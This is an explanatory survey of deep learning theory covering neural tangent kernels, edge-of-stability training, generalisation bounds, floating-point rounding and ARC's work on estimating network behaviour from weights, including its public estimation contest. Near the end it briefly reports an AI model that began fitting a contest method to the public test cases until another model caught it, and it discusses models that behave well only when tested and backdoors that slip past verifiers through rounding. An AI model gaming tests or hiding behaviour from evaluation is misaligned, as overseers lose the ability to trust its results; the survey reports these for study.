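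If K were constant, researchers could also identify which training examples caused an output. If the network's outputs also started at zero, its final output for a new input would be a sum of the training labels, each multiplied by a coefficient that K determines. These coefficients would give each label's exact contribution, so researchers would not have to train 300,000 networks to estimate it, as Ilyas and colleagues did for datamodels.

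The theorem gives little indication of how wide a network must be. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, gives a version with explicit widths and a proof that a computer has checked step by step. It covers networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. For 16 training inputs of 8 numbers each, this version requires at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ neurons, whose weights would take up about 90 petabytes. Much smaller networks fit much larger datasets, so the figure mostly reflects how conservative the proof's bounds are. Zhu acknowledges that the result's practical scope is narrow.

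In the version submitted for review, Zhu's theorem assumed a limit on how far each neuron moves, and some of the printed code did not match the real code. The final version proves the limit and takes its listings directly from the source code.

### Do trained networks change inside?

A feature is a pattern in the input that some part of a network responds to. In the infinite-width limit described above, often called the lazy regime, each hidden neuron's response hardly changes during training, so the network learns by recombining the random features it started with. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), practical networks often operate far from this limit, in a "rich" regime where features adapt to the task.

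In the lazy limit, the curvature of the loss should hardly change during training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues followed a VGG image classifier on CIFAR-10 along the path that infinitely small steps would take. The largest curvature of its loss rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, a factor of about 350. In separate experiments, the rise was smaller in wider networks, as the theory suggests.

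*Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) measures the distance between a network's hidden-layer representations of different categories. Training leaves this distance unchanged at infinite width, but shifts it when the width is comparable to the number of training examples. One characteristic peak in the distance disappears when the labels are random, which suggests that the shift reflects real structure in the data.

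For a while, the main argument against the lazy picture was that it gave worse classifiers. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019), Arora, Du and colleagues showed how to calculate the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network exactly. The kernel classified 77% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, 5 or 6 points below finite networks of the same design trained without some standard aids. Later that year, *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* reported that a related kernel, with the effect of shifted and mirrored pictures built in, reached 89%, the same as AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012.

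The gap also depended on the type of network. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, 2020) found that kernels outperformed finite fully connected networks but did worse than finite convolutional ones. Large learning rates, and a common penalty on large weights, made finite networks stop matching infinite ones, so a developer who uses either should expect a mismatch even if the code is correct.

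The usual explanation for why kernels are less accurate than finite networks is that kernels can't learn features. Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, disputes this, because kernels still did worse when he prevented the finite networks from learning features. He attributes the gap at least in part to the optimizer, and reports that a new infinite-width model based on Adam-like training closes it. St-Arnaud (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, also challenges the view that the kernel cannot describe very wide or very deep networks. Poor accuracy is thus weaker evidence of missing feature learning than it once seemed. This dispute doesn't affect the direct measurements of curvature and internal distances.

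Newer work asks when finite width starts to matter:

- *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) finds significant effects on simple regression tasks once the number of training examples reaches roughly the square root of the width. For a width of 10,000, that is on the order of 100 examples.
- *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) reviews results on depth. In ordinary layered networks, corrections become important when the depth is proportional to the width. In recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, an earlier analysis found that they build up after a number of steps proportional to the square root of the width.
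- *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that finite networks can perform very differently from the infinite-width prediction. For fully connected networks, multiplying the kernel by a single number corrects most of the difference. Convolutional networks need a more complicated correction.

Infinite-width models are most accurate for networks that have not been trained. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025) compares the predicted distribution of an attention layer's outputs with simulations at widths from 16 to 1,024, and the match improves steadily with width. Wide random networks are therefore good for testing methods that estimate a network's behaviour from its weights.

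The linear formula may also be useful for fine-tuning, where a developer makes fairly small changes to a trained model. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a limit on how far a fine-tuned model can be from its linear approximation, and uses the approximation to predict how well fine-tuning will work. A developer can check whether the formula applies by calculating K for a few pairs of inputs before and after training, which takes only one gradient per input each time. If K has changed a lot, the formula is a poor guide to what the network should have done.

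### Training at the edge of stability

The textbook limit on the step size, 2 divided by the curvature, is easy to derive. On the loss (a/2)x², the gradient is ax, so a step of size h changes x to

x − hax = (1 − ha)x

If the step size h times the curvature a is greater than 2, the factor 1 − ha is below −1, so each step flips the sign of x and increases its magnitude, and training diverges. With a curvature of 20, a step size of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8 and shrinks x to about 1% of its starting value after 20 steps, while a step size of 0.11 gives a factor of −1.2 and grows x to 38 times its starting value in the same number of steps. A loss with many weights behaves like this along each direction of curvature, so the largest curvature has to stay below 2/h.

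In their 2021 experiments, Cohen and colleagues measured the largest curvature while training networks by gradient descent, using all the training examples at every step. In one fully connected network with a step size of 0.01, the limit was 200. The curvature rose to 200, and the weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, as the rule predicts. About 215 steps later, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump. The curvature then stayed at or just above 200, and the loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over long stretches, although the run should have diverged according to the simple theory.

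The researchers saw the same behaviour in eleven networks with different designs, in a small transformer, and in standard image classifiers. Training with step sizes small enough to obey the rule throughout was too slow to be practical. For the VGG network, the peak curvature of 2,227.6 would require a step size below about 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, training took 329 steps.

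The quadratic loss leaves out the fact that curvature changes as the weights move. A loss with two weights is enough to show the effect:

L(x, y) = (y/2)x² − gy

Here y is the curvature in the x direction, and the small positive number g represents whatever makes curvature rise in real training. One step changes x to (1 − hy)x and y to y + h(g − x²/2). While x is small, y keeps rising. Once y passes 2/h, x flips sign at every step and grows. When x² exceeds 2g, the swings themselves bring the curvature down, and once y is back below 2/h, x shrinks and the cycle begins again.

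This example isn't a real network, and nobody has fully explained why curvature rises during training. Zhu, Wang and colleagues proved in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022) that training on another simple function ends with the curvature close to 2/h.

With many sharp directions at once, the swings interact and can become chaotic, so predicting each one is hopeless. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, predict the average path instead. They argue that the swings affect the long-term path only through their average squared size, σ². With one sharp direction and largest curvature S, the averaged weights w follow

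dw/dt = −h(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

The extra term pushes the weights towards lower curvature. Only one value of σ² keeps S at 2/h, so the theory has no free parameters to fit to the data. In the two-weight example, this value is 2g, which is also the average of x² over a cycle.

The theory also covers several sharp directions and two more advanced optimizers. The researchers tested it on six types of network, including a transformer. The predicted path generally stayed close to the real one in weight space, and the network's outputs and average loss usually matched too, which is unusually good agreement for a theory of real networks.

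The theory still leaves out much of ordinary practice, including momentum and training on small random batches. Its derivation is not a rigorous proof. The theory becomes less accurate at large learning rates and often fails for networks with ReLU. The calculations also take so much computing that the researchers could test only small networks. In the 2021 experiments, the curvature did not always settle at a fixed value when training used small batches, although larger steps still led to flatter regions.

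These results mean that neither an occasional rise in the loss nor a curvature slightly above 2/h is by itself a sign of a bug. A better test is to try smaller steps. For any smooth loss, if the program computes the gradient correctly, a small enough step against it must lower the loss on the same examples. With a gradient of length 2 and a step size of 0.001, the loss should fall by about 0.001 × 2², or 0.004. If the loss rises however small the step (until rounding errors take over), the gradient calculation is probably wrong. If it rises only with the normal step, the network may just be at the edge of stability.

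### Why generalisation bounds said so little

A network generalises if it does well on new examples from the same distribution as its training examples. A generalisation bound is a proven limit on how much worse the network can do on new examples than on its training examples.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues exposed a problem with many of these bounds in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017). They gave the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures random labels and trained standard networks on them with the usual settings. One network reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures but did no better than guessing on test pictures, since the random labels had no pattern to learn. The same network got well over 80% of the test pictures right when trained on the true labels.

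Any bound that depends only on the network's design and the number of examples must be the same for real and random labels. With random labels, the gap between training and test error is 90 percentage points. The bound must therefore be at least 90 points for the good classifier trained on real labels too, which makes it vacuous (true but useless). Jacot and colleagues note that kernel methods can also fit random labels and still do well on real data, so the puzzle isn't unique to deep networks.

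The experiment also implies that a program can accidentally pair pictures with the wrong labels and still produce an excellent training curve. To catch the mistake, a developer needs separate examples with correct labels.

A simple bound shows where the difficulty comes from. For one network chosen in advance, the chance that its error rate on N random examples is more than g below its true error rate is at most e^(−2Ng²). Training picks a network after seeing the examples, so the bound has to cover every network it might have picked. If b bits are enough to describe any of them, there are at most 2ᵇ candidates, and the chance that any one of them misleads by more than g is at most 2ᵇe^(−2Ng²). Setting this chance to δ gives

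g = sqrt((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2N))

A classifier with as many weights as the 256-wide example network takes about 10.5 million bits to describe at 32 bits per weight. With 50,000 training examples, the formula allows the true error to exceed the training error by up to 853 percentage points. Compressing the trained network to 8,000 bits, using a scheme fixed in advance, would reduce this allowance to 24 points. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels can't be compressed that far, because the labels alone contain about 166,000 bits. Its allowance is at least 107 points, so the formula correctly guarantees nothing about its true error.

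Newer bounds for language models also rely on compression. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gives non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights. The bounds count each token, rather than each document, as a data point, and the proof accounts for the dependence between neighbouring tokens.

A rough calculation shows why this helps. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights stored at 2 bits each, 2 trillion training tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000. The loss on a token can be infinite, so the bound requires a cap. Mixing the model's probabilities with 10% uniform guessing limits the loss to 12.7. If we ignore the dependence between tokens, the formula gives a gap of about 0.16 × 12.7, or 2.0. If the training loss is 2, the loss on new tokens is at most about 4. Uniform guessing has a loss of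 10.4, so the bound is informative.

The newer bounds guarantee only an average loss for predicting the next token, in contexts like those in the training text. They don't cover other kinds of text, or whether an answer is true or harmful. They are also far too loose to show that a failure is rare. Even if the same 70-billion-weight model never failed in training, it would take about 10¹⁷ training tokens to show by this kind of argument that it fails on fewer than one in a million, nearly 50,000 times as many as it had.

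Fresh test data gives a much tighter limit on the true error rate. The network is already fixed when the test begins, so b is zero in the formula. With 10,000 new examples and 99% confidence, the true error rate is at most 1.5 percentage points above the measured one. Generalisation bounds may help explain why training works, but someone debugging a network who can collect new examples has little reason to use the bounds to estimate its error rate.

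### Rounding and the order of addition

Theorems usually treat weights and activations as exact real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits. Near 100 million, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million again.

Rounding can also make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Adding 10⁸, −10⁸ and 1 from left to right gives 1. Adding −10⁸ and 1 first gives −10⁸ after rounding, and adding 10⁸ then gives 0. Each neuron in the example network adds up 256 products, and a graphics processor may split such a sum among many units and combine the parts in whatever order is fastest.

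Rounding can break even simple mathematical properties. The SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never falls as x increases, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that its 32-bit version can fall. That version gives 0.9375 for an input of 15, but about 0.93749994 for an input of about 15.000003.

A proof about exact numbers can therefore fail for the program that people run. Consider

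f(x) = ReLU(x + 10⁸) − 10⁸, with x between 0 and 1

In exact arithmetic f(x) equals x, so a verifier can prove that f(x) is at least 0.5 whenever x is, but in 32-bit arithmetic f(x) is always 0.

Researchers have shown that rounding errors can invalidate proofs from real verifiers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found altered pictures that fooled image classifiers even though a verifier had proved that no such pictures existed. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks with a backdoor that a verifier missed because of rounding. These results show that an attacker who knows about rounding can get past a proof, but not how often rounding invalidates a proof by accident, because both teams looked for such failures on purpose.

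One remedy is to verify the actual program, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested how well general software verifiers do this. Their benchmark has 912 small C programs, ranging from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 weights, and they knew in advance whether each program satisfied its stated property. For functions with one 32-bit input, they could try all 4.3 billion possible inputs. Two such inputs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which is too many to try.

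On average, the eight verifiers gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no definite answer for the remaining 86%, so about one in five of their answers was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Giving them the code of the mathematical functions that the programs call barely helped. Most of the tools improved a lot between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark came out, so some of the weakness may come from a lack of attention to this kind of program. For now, a developer has to choose between proofs that ignore rounding and tools that account for it but work only on tiny programs.

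### The same prompt, different answers

Rounding also makes some failures hard to reproduce. A user can usually stop a language model from choosing its tokens at random by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the token with the highest score. With fixed weights and a fixed prompt, the answer should then be the same every time.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion weights, the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

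The cause was the server's load. A server handles several requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to split up the sums depends on the batch size. Other people's requests can therefore change the order of addition, which affects rounding. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference decides which one is chosen, and all the text after it may differ.

He and colleagues rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 answers in a separate test with a smaller model. Much of this difficulty therefore arises because operators choose speed, and a developer who needs to reproduce a fault can choose differently. A customer who can reach the model only over the internet usually can't, so a reported failure that doesn't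 recur may still have happened as described.

### Theory that already guides practice

Despite these mismatches, theory can help developers choose a learning rate. Trying many rates on a very large model is too expensive, and the best rate for a small model is usually wrong for a wider one.

The popular optimizer Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. A neuron with n inputs multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the n products. Training moves the weights in directions that agree with the inputs, so the changes mostly add instead of cancelling, and the neuron's total shifts by about nη times the size of a typical input. Doubling the width therefore doubles the shift, and η has to shrink in proportion to 1/n to keep the shift the same. For example, a rate of 0.001 at width 256 becomes about 0.00003 at width 8,192.

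In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) worked out such rules for every type of layer. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and transferred the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published results for that size, and the tuning took 7% as much computing as training the large model once.

These rules also come from an infinite-width limit, but with a different scaling that lets the features change. So infinite width alone doesn't make the lazy picture unrealistic. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* explains that the starting scale, learning rate and width together determine which regime a network is in.

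Developers can also use the rules to test their code. They train the same network at several widths for a few steps and plot the typical size of the activations in each layer. If the code follows the rules, the sizes should be about the same at every width. If they grow or shrink steadily with width, some layer probably has the wrong scaling. The test takes minutes and can catch a mistake that might otherwise appear only in the full-sized model.

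*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that successes like this are the beginning of a real science, which it calls learning mechanics. Its fourteen authors include Arthur Jacot and Jeremy Cohen, whose work on kernels and the edge of stability appears above. They point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient during training and repeat any experiment, which few other sciences allow. They see complexity as the obstacle, but note that physicists have often found simple laws for complicated systems. As evidence that this science is emerging, they cite solvable special cases, useful limits, empirical laws such as those relating a model's loss to its size and data, theories of training settings, and patterns that recur across very different networks.

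Simon and colleagues also concede that networks still rely on methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in everyday practice. The case for a theory of averages still seems strong, because central flows and learning-rate transfer both make numerical predictions that other researchers can check. But Simon and colleagues aim mainly to describe coarse statistics of training, and they expect their theory to break down in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. Someone debugging a network to find one wrong answer in a million, or a planted trojan, is often dealing with such a case.

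## Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights, without running any inputs through it. In ARC's example from the first section, a catastrophe requires three independent one-in-a-million conditions. At 1.5 million passes per second, random testing would take about 21,000 years on average to produce the catastrophe, while testing the conditions separately would take a few seconds.

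For real networks, whose structure is more complicated, ARC wants an algorithm that takes a formal explanation of the network and calculates the average from it. The explanation could be as long as the list of weights and just as unreadable. Most interpretability research instead looks for partial explanations that people can follow.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, says that such an algorithm can always do at least as well as random sampling. The network has weights θ and takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x, and the question is what its average output over x is for a given c. An estimator G receives the weights, the context, an explanation π and an error tolerance ε. According to the principle, every network architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π no longer than a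 fixed multiple of the weights, such that for every ε:

1. G takes at most a fixed multiple of 1/ε² times as long as one forward pass.
2. Averaged over random contexts, the squared error of G is at most ε² times the variance of the output over x.
3. G is "mechanistic".

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves with 1/ε² passes. If ε is 0.01, G may take about as long as 10,000 passes, and its typical error must be within 1% of the output's standard deviation. Without the context, G would have to answer only one question about the network, and π could contain the answer. With a huge number of possible contexts, π is too small to hold all the answers.

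ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one ARC researcher's own views, offers the working rule that a mechanistic method never assumes unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. Running the network on 100 of those inputs then gives 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would count those 100 outputs but keep its estimate of 0 for all the others, giving an average of about 0.0001.

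This rule looks absurd for a network that always outputs 1, but ARC answers that a network can't do this by accident, so a short explanation must exist, and G should have received it. The rule is strict because ARC worries about models that behave well whenever someone tests them. A method that extrapolates from tests would predict that such a model will keep behaving well.

Another of ARC's examples shows how a mechanistic method might keep up with sampling. A circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a rough analysis suggests 50%. Noticing the difference takes about 10,000 random samples. Suppose the explanation is that only the first 10 bits affect the output. G can then try all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer. If it has time for only 512, it can assume that the circuit outputs 1 on half of the rest. Provided the outputs have no further pattern,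 its typical error is about half that of an estimate from 512 random samples.

The principle would be useless if nobody could find the explanations. ARC therefore has a second version, in which another program monitors the network during training and builds the explanation along the way, taking no more than a fixed multiple of the training time. If building the explanation took as long as training, the total time would double.

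### Cumulant propagation

So far, ARC has made the most progress with random networks, which have no learned structure to explain. Its method, cumulant propagation, calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer.

Cumulants are quantities that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulant of a number is its mean. The second-order cumulants are its variance and its covariances with other numbers, and a covariance measures how much two numbers rise and fall together. Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided a distribution is, as well as relations among three numbers that don't show up in any pair. In a normal distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero, so these higher cumulants describe how far a distribution is from normal.

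A network with one input x and three neurons shows what each order contributes. Let x be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The exact average of y is 0.167. To estimate it without samples, we can use a standard formula. If a number z is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of ReLU(z) is

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left. The neurons a and b each have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, so the mean of a + b − 1 is −0.202. The estimate of y now depends on which cumulants we keep:

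- With only means and variances, the variance of a + b − 1 comes out as 0.682, and the formula gives 0.238 for the average of y.
- The neurons a and b are never positive together, so their covariance is −0.159. Including it lowers the variance to 0.363 and the estimate to 0.153.
- The sum is also lopsided, with a third cumulant of 0.218. Correcting for this adds 0.013, which brings the estimate to 0.165, within 1% of the exact value.

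For a whole network, the algorithm tracks cumulants up to some chosen order K:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. For independent standard normal inputs, each variance is 1 and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. At each grid of weights, calculate the new cumulants as weighted sums of the old ones. This step adds no error of its own.
3. At each ReLU layer, approximate the ReLU by polynomials that fit it well under a normal distribution, and use them to calculate the new cumulants up to order K.
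4. Continue to the output, and report its estimated mean.

The computation required grows quickly with the order of the cumulants. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 second-order cumulants, 16.8 million third-order ones and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, although many are duplicates. A factorised version of the algorithm stores the highest-order cumulants more compactly. It gives the same answer and runs about n times faster on a network of width n.

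The simplest version of step 3 doesn't work well enough. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different neurons is about 1/√n, so the omitted terms whose neurons are all different are tiny. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink with width, so the omitted terms that repeat a neuron stay large. Wu and colleagues calculate those terms more carefully and, when K is odd, also keep one extra number that summarises the next order. When they removed these two adjustments, the error no longer fell as the network got wider.

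### What the May 2026 paper found

In a May 2026 paper, Wu and colleagues proved that the factorised algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², where n is the network's width. Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², because it needs about 1/ε² passes and each pass uses about n² weights per layer. For wide enough networks, the factorised algorithm is therefore faster by a factor proportional to the width.

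The proof requires random, independent weights and a depth that stays fixed as the width grows. The activation functions must be polynomials, which excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues expect the result to hold for ReLU too. The tolerance must also be small, with ε² no larger than about 1/n². At width 256, that is roughly the accuracy of 65,536 samples. The error is an average over random weights, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a good estimate for every network.

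They tested the algorithm on ReLU networks, including the example network from the first section, which has width 256 and 4 hidden layers. They approximated the true averages using about 17 billion samples per network. With 2 hidden layers, the factorised versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with the same number of FLOPs. With 4 hidden layers, they mostly had 10 to 100 times less error, and in some cases over 100 times less. With 8 hidden layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

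These comparisons count FLOPs rather than running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often run slower than sampling, and attributes this to a lack of effort on making the code fast. Sampling might therefore still be the better way to estimate a random network's average output today.

The rare-event results are more relevant to debugging. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU layer with a step that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of an unusual event. The third-order algorithm took about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, plain sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error was still under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. Plain sampling would need about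 6 million samples to match it. The algorithm beat the alternatives tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

Extrapolation did better here than in Wu and Hilton's experiments on language models, where importance sampling outperformed it. But this task is much easier. The event is a single number crossing a threshold in a random network, and that number is close to normally distributed. Such a network contains nothing like a planted trojan or an isolated failure region.

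The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so researchers can also use it to train a network. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, following the gradient of the estimated error instead of the error on sampled inputs. This worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation, probably because the estimates become less reliable as training makes the weights less random.

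### The trouble with depth

Each layer's approximation adds error, and the next layer works from the result. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, divided by the variance of the output, is at most

c × (L/n)ᴷ

where L is the number of hidden layers and c depends only on K. With n = 256 and K = 3, going from 4 hidden layers to 32 raises this limit by a factor of 8³, or 512. On the same scale, sampling with N passes has an error of 1/N whatever the depth. If c were 1, the third-order method would be as accurate as 262,144 samples at 4 layers, but only as accurate as 512 at 32 layers. To get the old accuracy back, the network would have to be 2,048 neurons wide.

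### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC was confident that its methods could be improved, and in May 2026 it launched a public contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. The program may also run the network on inputs. AIcrowd counts the program's FLOPs and multiplies its mean squared error by the share of the FLOP budget it used, or by a fixed minimum share if it used less than that. Lower scores are better.

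The first main phase, which opened in June, used a width of 256 and raised the depth from 8 layers to 32 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The budget allowed about 65,000 forward passes. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best-performing methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. ARC, however, had said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether.

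Most of the details come from participants. *A technique census of Phase 1* summarises the methods that entrants described on the contest forum, so many of its measurements are second-hand. When the phase closed, jamesrahenry (2026) updated it under the same title. One entrant, kwon, found that the gain from ARC's third-order program fell from 46 times at depth 4 to 1.3 times at depth 32, where it was also unstable. The census doesn't give the baseline for this gain. The fourth-order program ran out of memory on a machine with 122 GB.

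The same entrant found that the third-order error grew 3.1-fold, 7.9-fold and 11.8-fold over three successive doublings of depth, or about 290-fold in total. The conjectured limit grows 512-fold over the same range. Another group, Team Puffi, found that the error grew roughly as depth to the power 2.7 for the third-order method and 4.1 for the fourth-order one. The conjecture gives powers of 3 and 4, so it seems to describe the problem fairly well.

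The leading published entries still ran the network on inputs, but chose those inputs carefully. The contest's networks have no biases, so doubling an input doubles every output. Entrants could therefore calculate the average over the input's length exactly and vary only its direction. At least four used 66,048 directions from 129 sets of perpendicular axes, arranged so that every axis in one set makes the same angle with every axis in the others. This reduced the squared error to about 2 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for plain sampling with the full budget.

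Calculations from the weights were much less accurate without sampling. Team Puffi's best sampling-free entry had 14 times the squared error of its best entry overall. It still improved on ARC's method by compressing the fourth-order cumulants into at most four patterns, which gave 48% less error than the full fourth-order method with about 1/200 of the computation. Team Puffi also used a calculation from the weights to correct the sampled numbers partway through the network, which reduced the final error by about 18%.

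An entrant called trim_qewas replaced some of the estimated quantities inside such a calculation with their true values. Using the true variances made the final answer 8.5 times worse, apparently because the other approximations had been compensating for errors in the estimated variances. Someone debugging this estimator could therefore correct a wrong number and get a worse result.

The comparison also depends heavily on the computing budget. In a reply to *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, another entrant's write-up, jamesrahenry compared a basic calculation from the weights with plain sampling, giving sampling twice as many passes as the width of the network so that both used about the same computation. The table shows the squared error of the calculation divided by that of sampling, so the calculation wins wherever the number is below 1:

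| Layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

At the Phase 1 size, sampling with 512 passes is about as accurate as the calculation. The contest allowed about 65,000 passes. The extra passes reduce the squared error of sampling by a factor of more than 100, but the error of the calculation does not change unless the calculation uses a higher order.

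The best entrants published nothing, so the top scores on the leaderboard remain unexplained. At the final public rescoring, two entries with extraordinarily low errors disappeared from the board. The new leader had a squared error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, about a fifth of what the careful choice of directions achieves. Another participant has a proof that no other fixed set of the same number of directions, averaged with nonnegative weights, could do much better than the set the entrants used. The leader must therefore be using a different method, perhaps one that adapts to each network. ARC might call that method mechanistic.

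Some public scores may also reflect fitting to the particular test networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed out an entry that used exactly the same number of FLOPs on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones. Another participant reported that an AI model helping with the work had begun fitting its method to the public test cases, until a second model detected this. AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries privately when it announced Phase 2, so all the scores here come from the public board.

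### A wider and shallower second phase

For Phase 2, AIcrowd changed the networks to width 1,024 and depth 16, with the stated aim of making methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The budget again allows about 65,000 passes. The ratio of depth to width, 16/1,024, equals the 4/256 of the 4-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues clearly beat sampling, so the conjectured error limit is the same.

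The early reports fit this. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a one-person entry in about tenth place on the public leaderboard that uses factorised third-order cumulant propagation and about a quarter of the budget. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) combines a second-order calculation with sampling, weighted 0.75 and 0.25 respectively, and reports a score 25% better than its baseline. Submissions close on 17 October 2026, and one participant says AIcrowd will announce the winners on 15 November.

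If cumulant propagation does well in Phase 2, that would support the theory of how its error depends on width and depth. It would be weaker evidence that the method suits the networks people use, because the organisers chose the new network shape partly to favour it. ARC also says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, although the main prizes depend only on the score.

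### Networks that have been trained

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation every time training changes the weights.

Cumulant propagation won't work unchanged on a trained network. It starts from a normal distribution and keeps the lowest-order corrections, which are usually the largest when the weights are random. Training can make a few specific high-order relations important, for example when a neuron responds only if eight inputs have a particular pattern. The explanation would have to specify which of these the estimator should track. One idea is to describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw, though ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated.

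ARC has come closest with a network that has one very wide hidden layer and in which only the second layer of weights is trained. ARC approximates the network by a polynomial in its inputs and records the coefficients in the explanation, which has enough room for them if the hidden layer is wide enough. Each cumulant of the output is then an infinite sum of terms built from those coefficients. At the end of 2025, ARC could approximate this sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but was still looking for an efficient method for layers that were only large.

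ARC's *AlgZoo*, by contrast, is a collection of extremely small networks trained in the ordinary way. They have between 8 and 1,408 weights and are trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The networks for this task are recurrent, meaning they read the list one number at a time and apply the same weights at each step.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 weights and takes two numbers as input, so it only has to identify the smaller one. It gets this wrong for about one in 13,000 pairs. ARC worked out why from the weights. The network divides the plane of possible inputs into wedges, and within each wedge the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ determines its answer. The answer should change exactly on the line x₀ = x₁, but in two opposite wedges a₀ and a₁ differ by about 1 part in 2,048, which tilts the boundary by 1/4,096 of a radian.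 The network is wrong on inputs that fall between the tilted line and the correct one. These inputs form two slivers that together cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π, or about 1 part in 13,000.

This calculation takes only a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to find a few mistakes. The debugging is also complete, because ARC identified the two coefficients responsible for the mistakes and could write down weights that produce none.

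A larger model with 32 weights reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by using approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately. ARC then built a version of the model by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

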